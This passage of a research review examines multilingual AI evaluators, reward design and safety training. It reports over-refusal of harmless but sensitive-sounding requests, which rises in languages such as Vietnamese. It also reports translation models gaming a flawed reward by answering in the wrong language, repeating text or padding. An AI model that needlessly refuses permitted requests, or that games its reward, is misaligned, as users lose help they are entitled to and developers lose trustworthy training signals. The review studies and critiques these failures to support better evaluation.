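Qwen2.5 7B became more accurate on all six test sets, by 1.4 to 6.0 points. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.3 to 3.1 points on the two sets they were tested on. Reconsidering in a single language also helped, but less. On XCOPA, a test of cause and effect in 11 languages, including Quechua and Haitian Creole, accuracy was 58.6% at first, 60.7% after reconsidering in one language and 63.4% with the translations. A majority vote among the translations scored only 49.0%.

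Agreement across languages can rise without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts an answer in three languages and correctly rejects it in the fourth. If it reads its earlier verdicts and follows the majority, agreement rises from 0.5 to 1, while accuracy falls from 25% to zero.

The paper guards against this by measuring accuracy as well as agreement. Half of the test answers were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have scored only about 50%. The average gains are therefore real, but the problem appears after three rounds, when accuracy peaked while agreement kept rising. The paper describes the judge as becoming "more self-consistent but less accurate".

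Reconsidering also makes some correct verdicts wrong. In a group of items with moderate agreement, 18.1% of verdicts changed after one round and 11.9% were corrections. If both figures are shares of all verdicts in the group, about 6% went from right to wrong. Where agreement was high, 5.7% changed and 3.0% were corrections, so new errors nearly cancelled out the corrections. A developer without labelled answers in Yoruba can't tell when another round will introduce more errors than it corrects.

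The paper argues that languages contain complementary information because the chance that at least one of several verdicts is right grows faster when the verdicts come from different languages than when they come from repeated attempts in one language. But the verdicts are yes-or-no, so whenever two disagree, one of them must be right. Even four independent coin flips would include the right answer 94% of the time. The faster growth shows that verdicts vary more across languages, but the accuracy results are better evidence that this variation is useful.

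The method replaces one judgment with several translations and repeated verdicts. The paper suggests that developers could avoid this extra work by training a judge on the revised verdicts, but doesn't test the idea.

### Checklists in place of one score

A single reward for an answer in Yoruba doesn't show which qualities of the answer affected the score. In *Verifying the Subjective*, Sha and Zhu (2026) instead have a model work through a checklist that covers both general reasoning and the particular task. The model writes a justified critique of each answer, and the final reward combines the quality of the reasoning with a check that the language is consistent. They use this reward in GRPO, with adjustments for answer length and unstable training.

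For example, a checklist for a condolence letter might include whether the letter addresses an older reader respectfully, mentions the dead person correctly and avoids giving advice. A speaker of the language can check these judgments one at a time, which is much harder with a single score of 3.2. But a model that doesn't know the respectful form in Yoruba can still wrongly mark that item as met, so a checklist makes errors easier to find without necessarily preventing them.

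Sha and Zhu tested seven kinds of subjective task in 50 low-resource languages. They report substantial gains in reasoning and answer quality, especially where ordinary reward models had become much less reliable.

*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses meta-learning to address the shortage of preference pairs in some languages. Meta-learning trains a model on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples.

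### When training exploits a flawed reward

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, even when they score well only because of a flaw in the reward. Liu and colleagues measured how severe this problem can be in the translation study described above. They trained LLaMAX3, an 8-billion-parameter model, to translate, with its only reward being the score from MetricX, an automatic scorer that compares a translation with its source.

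| Reward | Outputs in the wrong language | Average length (tokens) | Overlap with human translations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83.0 | 17.3 |
| Quality score only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 2.4 |
| Quality score and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 13.0 |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 65.2 | 19.5 |

With the quality score alone, almost every output was in the wrong language. Models also learned to paraphrase the source without translating it, and to omit or add content. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, learned to repeat its own translation every time. MetricX, which can also compare a translation with a reference translation, apparently treated the repeated text as a perfect match.

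The language check corrected the choice of language, but the translations still overlapped less with human ones than before training. xCOMET, another learned scorer, still rated them higher than the original model's translations, so a developer who relied on learned scorers would have missed the decline.

The full reward adds word alignment to discourage both omissions and padding. An embedding model represents each word as a vector that depends on its context, and the method links source and output words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. If there are A links, m source words and n output words, then

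precision P = A / n, recall R = A / m, and alignment = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a source sentence and its translation each have ten words, with eight links. Alignment is 0.8. If the model adds ten unrelated words, precision falls to 0.4 and alignment to 0.53. If it instead leaves out half the translation and half the links, recall falls to 0.4 and alignment is again 0.53. The complete reward is

−25 if the output is in the wrong language, and otherwise quality score + 20 × alignment.

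The padding or omission therefore lowers the score by about 5.3 points. Copied source words align very well, so this term could encourage a model to mix languages. To prevent that, one detector first removes passages in other languages. A second detector then identifies the language of the rest, and the method calculates alignment. Some language pairs naturally have fewer links than others, but this doesn't distort training, because GRPO compares only translations of the same sentence into the same language.

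The training needed only sentences in 22 source languages, with no translated text. Overlap with human translations rose by an average of 2.2 points across 1,414 translation directions. Fine-tuning on the best of 32 translations, ranked by the same reward, achieved 1.6 points without reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B gained only 0.5 points.

Human judges confirmed an improvement in two translation directions. From English to Kannada, they preferred the trained model's translation in 51% of cases and saw no difference in 39%. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the figures were 42% and 34%. The method is still limited by its reliance on MetricX, which is built on a model that covers 101 languages and whose scores may mean little in other languages.

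### A reward that invited long answers

In *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Thai headlines for Chinese news. Their reward came from a multilingual reranker, a model that search systems use to judge how relevant a text is to a query. The reranker read the Chinese article and the Thai headline, and the reward was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether they matched.

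The researchers fine-tuned the model on 10,000 Chinese–Thai examples, then used the reranker to train it on 100,000 Chinese texts without Thai versions. A longer headline can mention more of the article and so seem more relevant. The table gives an LLM judge's scores under different length controls. The reference headlines averaged 162 characters.

| Length control | Average length (characters) | Factual accuracy | Conciseness |
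|---|---|---|---|
| None | 867 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| Relative to the other outputs | 532 | 2.36 | 1.74 |
| Absolute limit based on the source | 180 | 1.39 | 1.60 |

The relative control penalized an output only if it was more than 2.5 times as long as the median output in its batch. If all the headlines get longer together, the median rises too, and the penalty never applies. This may be why the headlines were still over three times too long. The absolute limit kept them short, but their content became less accurate. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't solve the problem either, so the reward was probably the main cause.

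Su and colleagues accepted the long headlines temporarily, then fine-tuned the model once more on the original 10,000 examples to restore the headline style. An LLM judge preferred the final model to the one from before reinforcement learning in 72.3% of comparisons, but no Thai speakers compared the headlines. The final model had trained on the Thai examples for four passes and the earlier one for three, so some of the gain could come from the extra pass.

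No strong reranker existed for Tibetan, so the team trained a model to measure similarity between Tibetan and Chinese captions. The assistant's overlap score was 0.452 whether it was trained with Chinese or Tibetan references. This is encouraging for languages with few reference texts, but without results from before reinforcement learning, it's unclear whether the reward improved the Tibetan. Building the similarity model also required Tibetan–Chinese pairs, which many languages lack.

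### Making rewards comparable between languages

Comparing rewards for answers in different languages requires a common scale, as in the method by Guo and colleagues described earlier. To estimate the correction for each pair of languages, they had Aya Expanse 32B translate 30 reference answers and measured how similar the translations were to the originals. They also measured the similarity of mismatched answers to find the range of scores. During training, a separate component learns which languages yield high rewards for each topic or region and samples them more often. Answers in the wrong language get no reward.

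The correction depends on the quality of the translations. If Aya translates badly into a low-resource language, the supposedly equivalent texts will have low similarity. The correction will compensate as if the scorer had caused this, raising the reward for every answer in that language, including poor ones.

The method's lead over ordinary GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B also depends on an initial fine-tuning step that taught the model to answer in a requested language. Only the new method began with this step, and without it the lead disappeared. The method may need the step to work at all, but the headline comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of the extra fine-tuning. Most of the gain was in mathematics, and there was no average gain in languages absent from training.

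### What each remedy repairs

| Remedy | Main repair | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anugraha and colleagues | Order | Labelled examples and a strong model to write the reasoning |
| *When Languages Disagree* | Order | A judge that can translate, and several verdicts per item |
| Sha and Zhu | Order | Checklists and a model that can apply them |
| Liu and colleagues | Order, by closing gaps in the reward | Source text, a word aligner and language detectors |
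| Su and colleagues | Order, by rewarding content, then restoring style | A reranker or similarity model, and some parallel text |
| Guo and colleagues | Scale | Reference answers and translations for each language pair |

Most of these methods are designed to rank better answers higher. A more accurate judge could still give Hindi answers higher scores than equally good English ones, and Anugraha and colleagues didn't test for this. A developer who applies one threshold to all languages therefore needs to measure and correct each language's score offset. Retraining an evaluator can also change its offsets and margins, so old corrections may no longer work.

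None of these remedies directly corrects miscalibrated confidence. That still requires temperature scaling or a separate threshold for each language, and both need labelled examples. Agreement between translations could help identify doubtful verdicts, because the judge in *When Languages Disagree* corrected itself far more often when its first verdicts conflicted. But the paper didn't test agreement as a measure of confidence, and agreement wouldn't reveal a mistake that a judge makes in every language.

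## What this means for assistants used worldwide

OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users across all languages in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). A fault that appears only in a language used by 1% of them can still reach 12 million people.

Users don't see the reward scores or confidence thresholds that affect the answers they get. If a provider screens answers with one cut-off score for all languages, Ukrainian speakers may get bad answers that it would have blocked in English. If it applies an English confidence threshold to Tamil, Tamil speakers may get nearly twice as many unreviewed errors. An assistant can also be too cautious in a user's language and fail to help with a harmless request.

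### What safety training costs in each language

Safety training can make an assistant refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether this is a bigger problem for users outside English. They compared four open-weight models with unaligned versions, which lack the safety behaviour. If a model writes poor Thai, its unaligned version should too, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of safety training.

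The test used 300 harmless but sensitive-sounding English questions, which GPT-4o translated into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5-mini then judged whether the safety-trained or the unaligned version gave the more helpful answer. The Safety Cost is the rate at which GPT-5-mini preferred the unaligned answer, with ties counting as half and clear wins counting more than narrow ones. A score of 50% means that safety training makes no difference to helpfulness on average.

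| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1% | 28.4% | 17.5% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 44.1% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 51.9% | 40.0% | 37.6% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 54.7% | 41.4% | 36.9% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 53.9% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 48.9% | 40.9% | 38.6% | 45.0% |

The abstract's claim that non-English users "consistently" bear a higher cost is too strong. On average, the Safety Cost was higher outside English than in English by 19.3 points for Gemma, 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 points for Llama. For Qwen3, it was 10.3 points lower.

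Most of the figures for Gemma and Qwen2.5 are also well below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the safety-trained answer, even in Thai. One reason may be that the unaligned versions were slightly worse at ordinary tasks. On a set of general tests, the unaligned version of Gemma lost 2.5 points in English and 3.0 to 4.8 points in the other five languages. That weakness would lower the Safety Cost outside English, so it can't explain why the Safety Cost was higher there.

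The gap is mostly specific to sensitive-sounding questions. When Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary requests, the gap fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. Differences in answer length also explain part of the gap. Among pairs of similar length, it was 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

It is less clear why some languages do better than others. Yoon and colleagues suggest that Thai had a low Safety Cost in Llama because Meta officially supports Thai in that model. But Meta also supports French, which had a Safety Cost about 10 points higher than English in the appendix.

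English-only safety data doesn't necessarily lead to a higher Safety Cost in other languages, either. In a separate experiment, Yoon and colleagues trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one of them with 20,000 English safety examples. The Safety Cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages.

### Weaker protection and less help

In some languages, the safety-trained models were both less helpful and less safe than in English, so users did not get better protection in exchange for the unnecessary caution. Yoon and colleagues sent the models harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 judge the answers. Llama gave unsafe answers to 7.9% of requests in English, 16.2% in Vietnamese and 15.2% in Arabic. Its Safety Cost was also higher in Vietnamese and Arabic than in English, though only by 1.8 points in Vietnamese.

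Of the 20 combinations of four models and five languages, 8 had both a higher rate of unsafe answers and a higher Safety Cost than English. Vietnamese had both problems in three models, more than any other language. Some differences were tiny. For example, Gemma's rate of unsafe answers in Korean exceeded its English rate by a single answer.

The paper reports that most of the languages have this double penalty, but it measures protection differently, as the drop in unsafe answers from the unaligned model to the safety-trained one. By that measure, Qwen2.5 protected Thai speakers less than English speakers, because its unaligned version was less harmful in Thai. But its safety-trained version gave unsafe answers to 3.2% of Thai requests and 6.7% of English ones. That rate matters more, because Thai speakers use only the safety-trained model. Even by the paper's measure, only 9 of the 20 combinations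 have both problems.

Yoon and colleagues attribute Qwen3's lower Safety Cost outside English to safety training that often fails to take effect in other languages. Their data give this explanation limited support. Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of Korean requests, compared with 6.7% in English, but its rate was the same in Thai as in English and lower in Chinese.

### Refusals and thinner answers

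Gemma refused 53% of the hardest harmless questions in Vietnamese and 22% in English, while its unaligned version refused none in either language. The next table compares Gemma's extra refusals with its extra Safety Cost, averaged over the five languages. Both columns show percentage points above English, and the refusal figures are net of the unaligned model's refusals.

| Questions | Extra refusals | Extra Safety Cost |
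|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| OR-Bench | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 20.0 | 24.0 |

Refusals could account for most of the gap on the hardest set. On average across the three sets, they could account for at most about 9 of the 19 points, because each extra refusal per 100 answers can raise the Safety Cost by at most one point. A provider that counted only refusals would miss at least half of the average gap.

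The rest comes from answers that respond to the request but are less useful. GPT-4.1 sorted the judge's reasons into categories, and the most common reasons were that the better answer gave more practical steps or covered more of the question. These differences can be small. In one printed example, both answers explain how to test security cameras, and the judge rates the unaligned answer slightly higher because it has a few more checks.

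Some refusals may also be deliberate. One of the "harmless" questions asks for historical examples of homemade explosives and how people made them. The judge had instructions to ignore safety policy and prefer the fuller answer, so the Safety Cost includes refusals that a provider may want to keep.

To check the judge, Yoon and colleagues recruited one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, who compared about 100 pairs of answers without seeing its verdicts. Each speaker agreed with the judge on 76% to 78% of pairs. Excluding pairs that either the speaker or the judge called a tie, agreement was 93% in English, 88% in Korean and 90% in Chinese. This is good support for the judge in those three languages. No one checked it in Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai, which had several of the largest gaps.

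### Who gets the weaker model

A provider can save money by sending every request to a small model first and passing only the doubtful ones to a larger model. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tests this kind of routing in English, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. It uses three pairs of models, in which the small models have 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the large ones have 3 to 4 billion. The tasks are reading comprehension, exam questions and topic classification, all multiple-choice.

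The researchers measured the small model's confidence as the difference in probability between its two most likely answers. They then ranked the requests in all four languages together and sent the half with the lowest confidence to the larger model. The table averages the results over the nine combinations of task and model pair. The last column is the chance that the small model is less confident on an error the larger model would fix than on another request.

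| Language | Requests passed on | Final accuracy | AUROC for fixable errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 0.65 |
| Bengali | 53.0% | 49.1% | 0.60 |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 0.60 |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 0.58 |

English speakers were the most likely to get the weaker model in five of the nine combinations, Bengali speakers in three and Urdu speakers in one. The largest difference was for Qwen3 on reading questions, where the router passed 28% of English requests and 59% of Hindi ones to the stronger model.

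English speakers still got the most accurate answers, mainly because the small models were already better in English. Confidence was also a better guide to fixable errors in English. Speakers of other languages got more help from the larger model, but the router was worse at choosing which of their requests needed it.

Giving every language equal access to the larger model would raise accuracy by 1.35 points in English and lower it by 0.3 to 0.6 points in the others. This would slightly widen the accuracy gap, so a provider has to choose between equal access and more equal accuracy.

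Speakers of the other three languages would probably face longer waits more often, because requests sent to the larger model have to pass through both models. When the router passed on half of the requests, the slowest 5% took longer with the Qwen and Llama pairs than they would have with the large model alone. The researchers measured these delays for all languages together, so the size of the difference between languages is unknown.

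On exam questions, routing by confidence was barely better than choosing requests at random. Even among the most confident fifth of the small models' answers, 63% to 86% were wrong. A user would get many of these answers without the request going to another model, whatever the language. These were very small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the figures don't predict how current commercial assistants would perform. The study didn't include Swahili or Yoruba. If a small model were confidently wrong in Yoruba, the router could leave more Yoruba requests with it.

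### What developers publish by language

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic acknowledges that the quality of its assistant's output varies by language. The card's section on multilingual performance uses two tests: GMMLU (Global-MMLU), the exam questions that Huang and colleagues also used, and MILU, a similar test for Indian languages. Both have fixed correct answers, so they don't depend on an LLM judge. But a high score on either doesn't show that an assistant refuses the right requests or sounds polite in Tamil.

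*Section 8*, a summary of the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports safety tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model responded safely to 97.84% of harmful requests overall, with minimal differences between the languages. That is encouraging for hundreds of millions of people, but all seven languages are among the world's most widely spoken. The result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in Hausa or Zulu, where Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training worked poorly for one model.

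The wider industry has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training outside English is rare and limited to a handful of high-resource languages. Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests of whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are even more concentrated in English. In February 2026, the signers of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognized the need for evaluations in under-represented languages.

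An assistant may still refuse some harmful requests in a language it had no safety training in, because refusals often transfer between languages. But a provider can't know how well they transfer without testing in that language.

In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026) reports that Anthropic published research in July 2026 showing that Claude expresses different values in different languages. It tends to be warm and reassuring in Hindi, but more rigorous and more willing to challenge the user in English and Russian. In Arabic it is brief and deferential. Some of these differences may suit local preferences. hilaryan also reports that in Indonesian, Claude carries out requests without mentioning its own uncertainty. This is harder to defend, because an Indonesian speaker would have less warning of a possible mistake than an English speaker.

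### From test results to harm in real use

The evidence on safety training and routing comes from laboratory studies. Researchers chose the questions, and nobody tracked what users did with the answers. A needless refusal might delay one person by a few seconds and leave another without medical advice. The Safety Cost treats these cases alike, and it doesn't show how often people ask such questions in Vietnamese.

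Usage records could help, but they miss some failures. A provider can count how often Vietnamese speakers rephrase a request after a refusal or switch to English, but it can't easily count those who give up, or those who believe a wrong answer and never complain. If complaints go through an English form, few complaints from Yoruba speakers would be weak evidence that the assistant works well in Yoruba. Establishing harm would require following up individual cases with people who speak the language.

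### Checks before launching in a language

A provider can look for most of the failures described so far before it offers an assistant in a new language.

| Check | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Have native speakers compare pairs of answers written in the language, then see how often the evaluator agrees | An evaluator close to guessing, as in Bodo and Santali |
| Score equally good answers, and equally bad ones, in English and the new language | Score differences that let bad answers through or block good ones |
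| Measure accuracy among the answers above the confidence threshold | An English threshold that lets too many errors through, as in Tamil |
| Compare the assistant before and after preference tuning | Tuning that makes answers worse, as in Swahili and Bengali |
| Send harmful requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous | Unsafe answers and needless refusals, as in Vietnamese |
| Record which language the assistant replies in | Safe refusals in the wrong language, as in Slovak |
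| Ask for advice that depends on local services or manners | Answers that assume the reader lives somewhere else |
| Count how many requests reach the larger model, and check the final answers | A router that leaves errors with the small model |

Providers should check early whether the evaluator can distinguish good answers from bad ones, because most corrections for scores and confidence rely on this ability. If it can't, the provider needs a better evaluator or human judges.

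Speakers of the language should write at least some of the test requests themselves, because translated requests rarely include the spelling, slang and mixing of languages found in everyday messages. The same speakers can label answers for several of the checks, which reduces the cost. Setting a confidence threshold may take only about 200 labelled items.

Rare failures take more testing. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

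p ≈ 3 / n.

A provider that finds no harmful answers to 100 Yoruba requests can be 95% confident only that the rate for similar requests is below about 3%. With 300 requests, the limit is about 1%. Large differences are much easier to find, and 100 questions per language were enough to show that Gemma refused far more often in Vietnamese than in English.

The provider also needs to plan for a failed check. It could launch for fewer tasks or, if it has enough people who read the language, raise the confidence threshold and have them review more answers. A new base model, evaluator or round of tuning can change the results, so the provider should repeat the checks after each one.
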